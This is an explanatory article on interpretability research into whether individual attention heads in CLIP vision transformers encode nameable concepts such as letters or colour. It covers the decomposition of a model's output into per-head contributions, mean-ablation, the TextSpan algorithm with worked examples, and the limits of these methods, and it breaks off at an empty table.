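# Do single attention heads in vision transformers specialise in human-interpretable concepts, and how can this be identified?

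## What is an attention head, and what would it mean for one to specialise?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them together through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that run in parallel. Each head gathers information from across the image and adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a running total, from which the network produces its final description of the image. A large model has a few hundred heads. Designers don't assign jobs to the heads, so any division of labour arises during training. Researchers have asked whether a single head ends up handling one thing that a person could name, such as colour or lettering, and what evidence would establish that it does.

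Two heads from the same CLIP model illustrate how much specialisation can vary. CLIP models, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learn to match images with captions. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the heads in the model's last four layers using TextSpan, an algorithm that searches a long list of phrases for those that explain most of the variation in a head's output. For one head, the top five phrases each described a photo of a single letter (V, F, D, T or X). For another, they described an Asian temple, city nightlife, a photo with the letter R, a mosaic, and a photo taken in the Rub' al Khali, a desert in Arabia.

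The letter head is L22.H8 (layer 22, head 8), and the other is L20.H9. Gandelsman and colleagues count from 0, so the 24 layers of this model (CLIP ViT-L) are numbered 0 to 23, and the 16 heads in each layer are numbered 0 to 15.

The two lists are not enough to conclude that L22.H8 detects letters or that L20.H9 has no coherent role. Five phrases about letters don't show what else changes the output of L22.H8. Gandelsman and colleagues consider several explanations for incoherent lists: the head may have no coherent property, the candidate phrases may lack the right words, or several heads may together perform a function that isn't visible in any one of them. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of how a head works.

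### How a vision transformer processes an image

The transformer was originally designed to translate text. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as possible. A text transformer takes a sequence of words as input, so they turned the image into a sequence too. The model cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length. The vector at each position in the sequence is called a token. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives HW/P² tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 14-pixel patches gives 256. The model also adds a learned vector for each position, because the patches alone don't indicate where in the image they came from.

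The model adds an extra token, called the class token, in front of the patches. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so it initially contains no information about the image. Its state after the last layer represents the whole image.

The tokens then pass through the layers. In ViT-Large (ViT-L), as Dosovitskiy and colleagues define it, each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers. Each layer has an attention stage, in which tokens exchange information, followed by a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every token separately. All the information the class token gains about the picture therefore reaches it through attention heads. The MLPs can transform what is already in the class token, but they cannot move information into it from the patches.

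Both stages compute an update and add it to the token's existing vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of small language models, calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The final class token is therefore its starting vector plus everything the attention stages and MLPs added.

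The same holds inside a single attention stage. The stage is usually described as joining the results of all 16 heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one output matrix, which makes the heads look inseparable. Elhage and colleagues point out that you get an identical answer if you cut the matrix into blocks, one per head, multiply each head's result by its own block, and add up the products. Each head's contribution is therefore exactly defined, and without that it would make little sense to ask about single heads.

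### What one head does

A head's work has two steps, and different weights govern them. Take the update that a head makes to the class token.

The head first settles where to look. It computes a query vector from the class token and a key vector from every token in the sequence. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and passes the scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive ones that sum to 1:

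attention weights = softmax(q·k / √d)

These weights differ from image to image. A weight of 0.6 on a patch means that the patch supplies 60 per cent of the head's mixture.

The value-output matrix determines what the head copies. The head multiplies each token's vector by this matrix, averages the results using the attention weights, and adds that average to the class token. The matrix is learned during training and stays the same for every image. In ViT-Large, it reduces a token's 1,024 numbers to 64 and then expands them again, so one head can pass on only a small part of what a token holds. Sixty-four dimensions are still far more than one concept needs, so this limit does not by itself force a head to specialise.

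Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, illustrate the split with an apple. The attention weights route information from the patch showing the apple to the class token, while the value-output matrix determines which information makes the trip, for instance the redness. With the same attention weights and a different matrix, the roundness could travel instead. ("Looking" and "copying" are of course only names for this arithmetic.)

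The step that sets the attention weights is easier to study than the step that moves information, because anyone can plot the weights as a heat map over the picture. The information moved is a dense vector, and no single number in it has to correspond to anything a person could name, which is why *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls this the opaque half of attention.

### CLIP and the shared image-text space

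CLIP offers a way to describe the opaque half in words. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained its two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The image encoder is a vision transformer in the versions that matter here, and the text encoder is a transformer that reads the caption. Each encoder ends in a linear projection, which multiplies its output by a learned matrix to place it in a vector space called the shared image-text space.

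Training works by comparison within large batches. Given N images and their N captions, there are N² possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. The measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their length. After training, the vector for a photo of a dog has a higher cosine similarity to the vector for the sentence "a photo of a dog" than to the vector for a sentence about a bridge.

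This arrangement lets CLIP classify images without further training. To sort pictures into a set of classes, one writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}", encodes the resulting sentences, and assigns each picture to the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to it. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples from the dataset being classified. The template helps by supplying context, since "boxer" alone could mean an athlete, but "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet" means a dog. Zero-shot classification is useful for studying heads because one can compare the model's accuracy with and without a given head.

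The shared space matters even more, because it lets us compare a single head's contribution with a caption. A linear projection of a sum equals the sum of the projections, so each head's contribution can be projected into that space separately, although one normalisation step complicates the calculation. For example, we can measure how closely L22.H8's contribution for a given picture aligns with "a photo with the letter V". Gandelsman and colleagues did this with models from OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart to OpenAI's release, so L22.H8 is a head in the OpenCLIP version of ViT-L. The same label in OpenAI's own weights refers to a different head.

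### What "specialised" can mean

Papers describe heads as specialised on at least three different grounds.

Some studies characterise a head by where it attends. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, computed the average distance across the image over which each head gathers information, which separates local heads from wide-ranging ones. But attention weights show only where a head gathers information, not what it copies. A head whose weights always fall on faces might copy information about age, expression or hair colour, or only the presence of a face. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out more generally that analysing attention weights alone neglects the vectors they multiply, and that a large weight conveys almost nothing if its vector is close to zero.

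Others judge specialisation by how a head's output changes from one image to the next, since a head that added the same vector for every image would carry no information about any of them. If the changes follow one property, the head is specialised in that property. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) uses the word this way, and treats a head as highly specialised when all five of its top phrases fit a single label. *DeAR* (2026) also starts from such phrases, and sorts heads into those tied to one attribute (such as colour or texture), those with a general function, and a mixed group in between.

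The remaining ground for saying that a head specialises is what the model loses without it. The standard experiment is ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring how performance changes. In mean-ablation, the experimenter replaces the head's output with its average over many images, which removes what the head conveys about the particular image. In *Beyond Head Importance*, a study of video transformers, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) warn that this identifies the heads a model relies on but gives limited insight into what those heads compute. The loss also depends on the task. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) call a unit task-irrelevant if deactivating it leaves performance unchanged, and noise if deactivating it improves performance. For example, a head that specialises in letters could well be noise for sorting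 dog breeds but indispensable for reading shop signs.

### A working definition

None of these grounds is enough alone. A useful definition takes the content of a head's output and the effect of removing it, and leaves out where the head looks. On this definition a head is specialised in a concept if it is

- coherent: its output varies mainly with that one concept, which a person can name;
- selective: its output varies little with other concepts;
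- causally relevant: removing it harms the model's handling of that concept more than its handling of others.

A head that carries several unrelated concepts is a mixed head. Many papers say "polysemantic".

Coherence and selectivity would be nearly the same requirement in a perfect experiment, but in practice a head can have a coherent description without being selective. People judge coherence from a handful of top-ranked phrases or pictures, which can mislead. Suppose a head's top phrases all name shades of blue. In ordinary photographs, blue often appears with sea and sky, so a head that responds to open water, not to the colour itself, would produce much the same list. Telling the two kinds of head apart requires pictures of blue cars and grey seas.

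A head can also be coherent and selective and still show no causal relevance. The simplest reason is redundancy. If two heads carry information about lettering, removing either one changes little because the other still supplies it, but removing both substantially impairs the model. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review that deals mostly with language models, Kadem and Zheng (2026) treat this as a basic difficulty for any test that removes one component at a time. If removing a single head has no effect, the head may be either useless or duplicated, so an experimenter who suspects duplication has to remove the heads together.

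Conversely, a head can be important without being specialised. This would be true of L20.H9 if removing it damaged the recognition of places, letters and patterns alike. The definition of "causally relevant" therefore includes a comparison, because a fall in overall accuracy alone would qualify any head the model relies on heavily, whatever information it carried.

### Why it matters

Much of the practical interest concerns spurious cues, features that correlate with the right answer in one set of images but not in another. For example, a model may recognise water birds by the water behind them. If particular heads encode location, removing them should make the model depend less on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues tested their head labels this way. *From What to How* (2025) looks for spurious behaviour in a CLIP-based melanoma classifier, where relying on the wrong cue could lead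 to a missed diagnosis. Madasu and colleagues investigate which heads contribute to social bias.

This kind of repair needs no retraining. Gentile and colleagues go further than removing whole heads by editing the value-output matrix itself, strengthening or weakening chosen directions to suppress background cues or unsafe content. The CLIP family of models is also still in use, and *Where To Look?* (2026) notes that recent vision-language systems widely use encoders based on SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP.

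Kadem and Zheng adopt a distinction between plausible explanations, which fit human intuition, and faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when somebody intervenes on the model. Five phrases about letters make a plausible account of L22.H8, but experiments are needed to test whether it is faithful. An engineer who acted on a merely plausible label might delete a "location" head when heads with other labels also carry location information, and then ship a model that still judges birds by their background, believing the problem solved.

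## How is one head's contribution to CLIP's image representation measured?

Testing whether L22.H8 responds to letters requires isolating that head's contribution to CLIP's output. Gandelsman and colleagues do this by writing the final image vector as a sum and picking out the terms that belong to the head. The method needs no extra training, only a record of the model's intermediate values as it processes an image.

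### From the whole vector to one head

CLIP computes its vector for an image I, written M(I), by multiplying the final class token by a learned projection matrix P, which in ViT-L turns 1,024 numbers into 768. Because the final class token is a running sum, each part of it can be projected separately:

M(I) = P s + Σ_l P a(l) + Σ_l P m(l)

Here s is the starting vector of the class token, a(l) is what the attention stage of layer l adds to it, m(l) is what the MLP of that layer adds, and Σ_l is the sum over all layers.

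The attention terms split further, by head and by position:

a(l) = Σ_h Σ_i α(i,l,h) W(l,h) z(i,l)

The index h runs over the heads of the layer. The index i runs over positions, with 0 for the class token and 1 to N for the patches. The vector z(i,l) is the token at position i as it enters layer l, α(i,l,h) is the attention weight that head h gives this position when it updates the class token, and W(l,h) is the head's value-output matrix. Projecting a single term gives the smallest piece of the decomposition:

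c(i,l,h) = P α(i,l,h) W(l,h) z(i,l)

For a 224-pixel image, ViT-L has 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 of these pieces, each a vector in the shared space. Adding up the 257 that belong to one head gives that head's direct contribution:

c(l,h) = Σ_i c(i,l,h)

The dot product c(l,h)·t, where t is the text vector of some phrase, measures how far the head's contribution moves the image representation towards that phrase. The dot products of all the components add up to M(I)·t. CLIP's similarity score is this total divided by the lengths of M(I) and t. The length of M(I) is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect which phrase scores highest. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, write M(I)·t as a sum of one number for each combination of layer, head and position, plus a remainder for the MLPs and the starting vector.

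One can also measure the length of a head's contribution, which doesn't require choosing a phrase. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the length of what a text-reading head adds to the class token as a sign that the head has become active. They suppress the head only when that length is well above its usual value on pictures without text.

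### Layer normalisation

The formulas so far omit layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before the next stage uses it:

LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x. The vectors γ and β are learned (γ multiplies x entry by entry), and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The input to every attention stage is normalised, which the formula can account for by using the normalised z(i,l). Many versions of CLIP also normalise between the last layer and P. This is harder to account for because σ depends on the whole final vector, so one head's contribution can't be normalised on its own.

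Gandelsman and colleagues run the model on the image, record μ and σ, and treat them as constants, so normalisation becomes a multiplication and a shift. They absorb the multiplication into P and divide the shift equally among all the c(i,l,h). The equal division is a convention, since there is no reason to credit one head with more of the shift than another. Fixing σ matters a little more, because the method ignores how σ, and therefore the scale of every other contribution, would have changed if a head had written nothing.

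### Mean-ablation in a small example

Suppose a model has only three heads, and t is the text vector for "red". On a photo of a red car, the heads score 0.20, 0.03 and 0.01 along t, for a total of 0.24. Their average scores over a large set of images are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01.

Mean-ablating the first head replaces 0.20 with 0.05, and the total falls to 0.09, the score of the average picture. The total therefore no longer indicates that this car is red. Mean-ablating the second head changes nothing, because its score on this photo equals its average. If the same were true of every photo, the head would be adding a constant, and its direct contribution would carry no information about redness.

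Setting the first head to zero would have given a redness score of 0.04, which is lower than the average picture's. Zeroing removes both the 0.05 that the head adds on average and whatever is specific to this picture. Replacing the head's output with its average removes only the part specific to this picture.

In the real experiments, Gandelsman and colleagues replace whole vectors, often for many components at once, and measure the loss in zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 object categories. They make the replacement in the finished sum, after the later layers have run on each component's true output, so the experiment tests only the components' direct contributions.

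### Which components matter directly

The MLPs matter very little by this measure. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for three OpenCLIP models before and after Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct contributions of all MLPs at once. The head counts come from *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Heads in the last four layers | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, all MLPs mean-ablated (%) |
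|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 12 × 12 = 144 | 48 | 70.22 | 67.04 |
| ViT-L-14 | 24 × 16 = 384 | 64 | 75.25 | 74.12 |
| ViT-H-14 | 32 × 16 = 512 | 64 | 77.95 | 76.30 |

Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the attention layers from the first up to a chosen layer, and varied which layer they chose. Accuracy hardly changed until the ablation reached the last four layers, then dropped drastically. In a separate test on ViT-L, they kept only those four attention layers, replaced everything else with its average, and projected each remaining head's contribution onto 60 directions taken from text. The model still classified 72.77 per cent of the images correctly, against 75.25 per cent when intact.

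They therefore labelled only the heads in the last four layers, which in ViT-L means 64 out of 384. This makes sense for a method that describes direct contributions, since there is little to describe in a contribution that barely changes between images. Later work largely kept to the last four layers, as Madasu and colleagues did in their study of six CLIP models. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, automated the decomposition and extended it to other vision transformers.

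The four-layer cut-off is less firm than its wide use suggests. It is based on accuracy at classifying photographs by object, so a layer that directly contributed information about something else, such as lettering, could be left out with little loss of accuracy. The cut-off also covers a different share of each model, a sixth of the layers in ViT-L and a third in ViT-B.

### Effects that pass through later layers

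A head can affect the image vector indirectly, even if it adds little to it directly. Its output stays in the residual stream, where later heads use it to compute their attention weights and values, and later MLPs transform it. The decomposition attributes these indirect effects to the later components that add the results to the image vector, so part of L22.H8's measured contribution may be information that a head in layer 10 extracted.

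Measuring only direct contributions misses much of the MLPs' effect. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied the MLP neurons of OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers, numbered from 0. They calculated what each neuron passes to the output through later attention heads, and called this its second-order effect. When they mean-ablated the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6 per cent. The largest losses came from layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. So the MLPs add almost nothing distinctive to the final sum directly, but they supply much of what the late heads copy into it. In ViT-L the losses were smaller and spread over more layers.

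Another method is to alter a component and let the rest of the network run, so that the result includes every effect of the change. When Gandelsman and colleagues did this in the same neuron study, accuracy fell only to 52.3 per cent. They attribute the smaller drop to self-repair, in which later components compensate for what is missing. This method can therefore understate a component's role as well.

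For heads, the best evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who disabled each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP (ViT-B, layers and heads numbered from 0) one at a time in the running model. They measured how well the model found the right picture for a caption, using mean recall, which is the average of how often the picture came in the top 1, top 5 and top 10. Disabling L3.H11 lowered the score from 79.9 to 77.2, the third-largest drop for any head, although layer 3 comes well before the last four layers. Most early heads mattered much less on their own. Disabling any single head in layer 0 left the score between 79.9 and 80.2.

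These figures are not directly comparable with the ImageNet ones. Instead of mean-ablating the head, Lin and colleagues cut its attention to image patches to a tenth and rescaled the weights, for all tokens and not just the class token. They also did not measure the direct contribution of L3.H11. Still, the result shows that an early head can be important. The other 320 heads of ViT-L may include specialised ones that affect the output only through later layers, and a method based on direct contributions would miss them.

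### Where in the picture a contribution comes from

A head's total contribution is the sum of c(i,l,h) over positions, so the individual terms show where in the image that total came from. For a given head and phrase, one computes c(i,l,h)·t for every patch and plots the values on the image grid as a heatmap.

In the red car example, the first head's 0.20 might consist of 0.16 from a patch on the car, 0.05 from a brick wall, −0.02 from grass and 0.01 from the class token. (A real image has hundreds of patches.) An attention map of the same head would look different, because attention weights are never negative and do not depend on the phrase.

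Gandelsman and colleagues give the example of L22.H13, which they describe as a geolocation head. For one photograph, the phrase that best matched the head's output was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed most were those showing the Eiffel Tower. They also summed the maps over all heads and layers to separate objects from background in 4,276 ImageNet images with annotated outlines. The summed maps classified 75.21 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 65.67 per cent for raw attention.

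*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the last four layers separately, again summing over heads. It measured how often the patch with the highest score for an object's name fell inside a box drawn around that object in a photograph. For ViT-L the rate rose from 60.8 per cent in the fourth-last layer to 68.9 per cent in the last. Using the patches' own final vectors instead gave only 14.0 per cent, so the contributions hold local information that is hard to read from those vectors. For ViT-B the rate started at 38.4 per cent and reached 65.7 per cent.

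Both tests support maps summed over heads, but the maps of single heads vary more. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared each head's map with the true outline of the named object and gave more weight to heads whose maps overlapped it. This raised pixel accuracy on ImageNet from 76.78 to 78.79 per cent, which suggests that some heads draw more on the object and others more on its surroundings.

A patch can also be bright because of content elsewhere in the image, since by the late layers its token has taken in information from other patches through earlier attention. Kazmierczak and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a few tokens have unusually large values and tend to store information about the whole image. A map can be bright at these tokens' positions even if the patches there show nothing relevant. Kazmierczak and colleagues filter out such isolated peaks by replacing each value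 in the map with the median of its neighbourhood.

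## How does TextSpan attach words to a head?

The dot product c(l,h)·t scores a head's contribution against any phrase t, but someone has to choose which phrases to try. TextSpan, which Gandelsman and colleagues used to produce the lists for L22.H8 and L20.H9, automates this choice using a large set of images and a long list of candidate phrases, called the description pool.

The standard technique closest to TextSpan is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. PCA's directions have no names because they can point anywhere, whereas TextSpan chooses only directions that belong to phrases in the pool. This restriction makes the result readable, but m phrases capture at most as much of the variation as the best m directions do.

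### The algorithm, line by line

TextSpan treats every head separately. For one head, the steps are:

1. Run K images through the model and record the head's direct contribution for each. In ViT-L this is a vector of 768 numbers. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix C.
2. Encode the M phrases of the pool with CLIP's text encoder and stack their vectors as the rows of a matrix R.
3. Project each phrase vector onto the space that the head's outputs span, and discard the part that lies outside it.
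4. Take the dot product of every phrase with every output (D = RCᵀ), so that each phrase has one score per image. Add the phrase whose scores have the largest variance to the list.
5. Subtract from every output its component along the chosen phrase, and do the same to every phrase in the pool.
6. Go back to step 4 until the list holds m phrases.

If r is the vector of the chosen phrase, the subtraction in step 5 replaces each output c with

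c − (c·r / ‖r‖²) r

This keeps near-synonyms off the list. Once TextSpan has removed the direction for "red", a phrase about scarlet has little left to add.

Step 3 doesn't affect the first choice, because the part of a phrase vector outside the head's space adds nothing to the phrase vector's dot product with an output. But it does affect the subtraction. Suppose a head can write only in the first two of three dimensions, the text vector for "red" is (1, 0, 2), and one output is (3, 0, 0). Subtracting the component along the raw phrase vector leaves (2.4, 0, −1.2), which keeps most of the redness and adds a value in a dimension the head can't write in. If we first project the phrase to (1, 0, 0), the subtraction correctly leaves (0, 0, 0).

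The projection can also make two phrases with different meanings look almost identical, because TextSpan compares only the part of each phrase's embedding that falls inside the head's space.

These steps approximate a goal that Gandelsman and colleagues state exactly. They want the set T of m phrases that maximises the explained variance:

V(T) = (1/K) Σ_k ‖Proj_T(c_k − c_avg)‖²

Here c_k is the head's output for image k, c_avg is its average output, and Proj_T projects a vector onto the space spanned by the phrases in T. Dividing V(T) by the total variance of the outputs gives the share of variance that the phrases explain. Because the formula subtracts the average, any part of the output that is the same for every image adds nothing to V(T).

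TextSpan picks the best phrase it can find in each round and never revisits a choice. It works this way because no formula gives the best set of phrases directly, and a pool of 3,498 phrases contains more than four quadrillion sets of five, too many to try. The procedure is closely related to matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method.

### A worked example

Suppose a head's output has only two dimensions, and we show the model four photographs. The head's output is (3, 0) for a red barn, (−3, 0) for a green field, (0, 1) for a beach and (0, −1) for an office. The pool has three phrases, "red" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.6, 0.8) and "beach" at (0, 1). The average output is (0, 0), and the total variance is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5.

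The scores for "red" are 3, −3, 0 and 0, so their variance is 18/4 = 4.5. The scores for "dog" are 1.8, −1.8, 0.8 and −0.8, so their variance is 1.94. The variance for "beach" is 0.5. TextSpan selects "red", which explains 4.5/5, or 90 per cent, of the variance.

TextSpan then removes the red direction from everything. The barn and the field move to (0, 0), while the beach and the office stay where they were. The phrases change as follows.

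| Phrase | Vector in round 1 | Variance in round 1 | Vector in round 2 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 4.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| dog | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.94 | (0, 0.8) | 0.32 |
| beach | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

"Beach" now beats "dog", although it came last in the first round, and the two chosen phrases together explain all the variance.

After the subtraction, what remains of the runner-up, "dog", points in the same direction as "beach", so "red" and "dog" would explain as much variance as "red" and "beach". TextSpan picks "beach" because it doesn't restore the phrase vectors to their original length, so a phrase whose vector has been shortened by the subtraction scores lower. That is a sensible way to break the tie. But if we take "beach" out of the pool, TextSpan returns "red" and "dog" and still explains 100 per cent of the variance, even though the head was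 separating beaches from offices.

### Reading a list of phrases

TextSpan therefore considers a phrase's full meaning only when choosing the first phrase on a list. It chooses each later phrase by what remains after the earlier subtractions, and this remainder may have little to do with what the words ordinarily mean.

This can also strengthen the evidence for a label. For L22.H8, TextSpan chose "A photo with the letter V" first, and so removed everything that this phrase shares with other phrases about letters, presumably including much of the general idea of lettering. Phrases for F, D, T and X still came next, so the head's output seems to vary with which letter appears, as well as with whether there is any lettering. This is stronger evidence for the label than five descriptions of lettering in general would have been.

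Variance also doesn't depend on sign. In the example, the green field at −3 counted as much towards choosing "red" as the barn at 3. A phrase on the list names one end of an axis, and the other end could be green, grey, or something that isn't a colour. Gandelsman and colleagues look at both ends in some of their heatmaps, where they map the listed phrase that best matches the head's output for a given picture and the one that matches it least.

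The ranking depends on the images as well as on the head. With the same head and the same three phrases, but 40 photographs (the barn, the field, 19 beaches and 19 offices), the variance along "red" is 18/40 = 0.45 and the variance along "beach" is 38/40 = 0.95, so "beach" now comes first. This dependence is Gentile and colleagues' main objection to TextSpan and to other methods that work from a model's responses to a dataset, and it is why their own method analyses the weights instead.

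Real heads can also spread their output over many more directions than the head in the example does. Gandelsman and colleagues list five phrases for each head but don't report how much of the variance in its output they explain. Those five phrases can share a clear theme even if the rest of the head's output doesn't fit it.

TextSpan returns a list of phrases for a head but, as Madasu and colleagues note, doesn't assign the head a concept. Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists and named the roles by hand, which leaves room for judgement. For example, they call L23.H10 a counting head because its list includes phrases about groups of people and about written numbers. The two are associated in English, but a picture of four people and a picture of the numeral 4 have little in common visually.

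### Where the phrases come from

TextSpan can only return phrases from the pool it is given. Gandelsman and colleagues generated theirs with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Their prompt asked for a complete set of characteristics that could describe almost any photograph, each short, general and limited to a single concept. It included six sample phrases, among them "An image with cold green tones" and "Wildlife in their natural habitat". Both later appeared among the top five phrases for a head, the first for L22.H10 and the second for L21.H15, so some of the words that describe CLIP's heads came from the researchers' prompt.

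They then asked ChatGPT again for more phrases of the kinds found in the first results, such as colours and letters. The finished pool has 3,498 sentences.

There is a good practical reason for the second step. L22.H8 can only get a list of five letters if the pool contains at least five phrases about letters. With a single one, the other four places would have gone to whichever phrases happened to overlap with the remainder, and the head might have looked as muddled as L20.H9. But the step favours concepts that the researchers had already noticed. A concept that nobody thought to expand has fewer phrases to its name, and a head devoted to it will look less coherent than it is. (Bias in the pool can also make a head look more specialised than it is.)

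The phrases vary in quality. Some are concrete, such as "A bowl" or "Photo taken in Barcelona, Spain". Others, such as "Serendipitous discovery", "Subtle nuance" and "Resonant harmony", describe almost nothing visible, and one, "Intrica wood carvingte", is garbled. The algorithm uses only the phrases' vectors, so it can pick a vague phrase whose vector happens to lie in a useful direction. When "Resonant harmony" comes first in a head's list, it is hard to tell whether the head lacks a clear role or the pool lacked a better phrase.

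For comparison, Gandelsman and colleagues built three other pools:

- the 3,498 most common English words, according to a count of a very large Google text collection;
- 3,498 random vectors, which correspond to no text;
- 28,767 sentences from ChatGPT about particular ImageNet classes. For each class they asked for 40 characteristics that hold for almost all of its images, without using the name of the class.

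### Can the phrases stand in for the head's output?

The main numerical test measures how much accuracy the model loses when each head is restricted to the phrases TextSpan chose for it. Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the last four attention layers of ViT-L and, for each head, the directions of its 60 chosen phrases. Accuracy fell from 75.25 to 72.77 per cent.

Mean-ablating the MLPs alone accounts for 1.13 of the 2.48 points lost, which leaves 1.35 for the phrases and the early attention layers together. By this measure the reconstruction is very good.

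This result is still weak evidence that the words are right. Gandelsman and colleagues present it as reducing a 768-number vector to 60 dimensions that text can describe, but the value-output matrix limits a ViT-L head to 64 dimensions. Step 3 moves the phrases into that 64-dimensional space, so any 60 independent directions there cover all but four dimensions, whatever the phrases mean.

Directions chosen uniformly at random in a 64-dimensional space capture, on average, m/64 of the variance, where m is the number of directions, however the head distributes its output. That is 94 per cent for 60 directions and 16 per cent for 10. TextSpan captures more than this, even when its candidates are random vectors, because it selects from thousands of them. The share of variance captured by 60 phrases is therefore mostly a result of 60 being close to 64.

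Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the test with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 phrases per head, and the ChatGPT pool gave higher accuracy than common words or random vectors at every size. The smaller sets are more informative, because ten directions can't preserve accuracy just by spanning most of the space. If ten descriptions preserve more accuracy than ten of the best random directions, the descriptions must lie closer to the directions that the heads use to tell ImageNet classes apart.

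The results for the class-specific pool fit this reading. That pool is about eight times as large as the general pool, and it gave higher accuracy when each head had few phrases. At 60 phrases per head, the two were about equal, as we would expect if 60 phrases from either pool nearly fill the space. The class-specific pool's advantage with few phrases could come from its larger size, or from ChatGPT having written its phrases for the classes in the test.

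Even at ten phrases, a good score doesn't confirm the description of any particular head, because the test produces one number for all 64 heads. The muddled list for L20.H9 counts as much towards that number as the letters for L22.H8. The advantage over common words may also come partly from grammar, since CLIP learned from captions, and "Image with a red color" looks more like a caption than "red" does. A more direct test of the labels would be to swap the short lists of two heads and check whether accuracy falls. With lists of 60 phrases, the swap should make little difference, for the same geometric reason as before.

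### Checking the words against pictures

Gandelsman and colleagues also checked the phrases by eye. They took a phrase from a head's list, computed its dot product with that head's contribution to each image, and retrieved the images with the highest scores. If the phrase is "An isosceles triangle", the top images should show triangles. The ranking uses only that head's contribution, so a match means that the head's output carries the information.

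Most of the examples they show come from heads they selected, but they also picked three heads at random from the last four layers. They retrieved the top three ImageNet images for each of these three heads' first ten phrases, and report that the images fit the top phrase in most cases. This check could have failed, because TextSpan selects phrases by the spread of their scores, regardless of what the highest-scoring images show. In the worked example, with "beach" missing from the pool, searching for the images most typical of "dog" would have returned the red barn first and the beach second, and anyone looking at them would have noticed the problem.

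The check uses only the top three or four images, which come from the extreme positive end of the scale. It therefore can't show how the head treats images at the negative end, or how many triangles got a low score. It also can't show that the information is particular to this head. CLIP as a whole is good at finding pictures of triangles, and several of its heads might return similar ones. Running the same phrase through other heads and comparing the results would test this.

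Gentile and colleagues made this kind of check depend less on the researcher's judgement. They retrieved images from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web pictures, and asked a vision-language model to rate how well each set of images matched the phrases assigned to it. They compared their own method, which describes separate directions within a head, with two versions of TextSpan. One used TextSpan's original pool of phrases, and the other used concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. They concluded that, with either pool, TextSpan's descriptions were coarser than their own method's and missed part of what a head does. If they are right, a better pool of phrases won't fix the problem on its own.

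The other visual check compares images without using phrases. Gandelsman and colleagues took one image I and ranked all the other images I′ by the dot product of the head's contributions for the two images, c(I)·c(I′). The top-ranked images are the nearest neighbours of I by this measure. For one photograph, a head they had labelled a colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, while the counting head returned pictures with two objects.

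Unlike searching by phrase, this doesn't depend on the description pool, and it uses the head's entire output rather than only its component along one direction. It also gives some idea of selectivity, because a head that responds only to colour should return neighbours that match in colour and differ in most other ways. A mixed head might return neighbours that match one query photograph in colour and another in location. Seeing this difference takes many queries per head, and somebody has to judge what the neighbours have in common.

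The dot product is also an imperfect measure of similarity because it doesn't subtract the head's average output or correct for vector length. An image for which the head produces an unusually long vector can therefore rank high for many different queries without having much in common with them. Subtracting the average and using cosine similarity would reduce the problem.

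## Which concepts have been found in single heads?

The main text of Gandelsman and colleagues' first CLIP paper lists phrases for nine selected heads, each with a clear theme. The appendix lists five phrases for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L, so it better shows how common such themes are. For 20 of the 64 heads, all five phrases describe one property, and for ten more, four of the five do. The table sorts these 30 heads by concept.

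| Concept | All five phrases fit | Four of five fit | Sample phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
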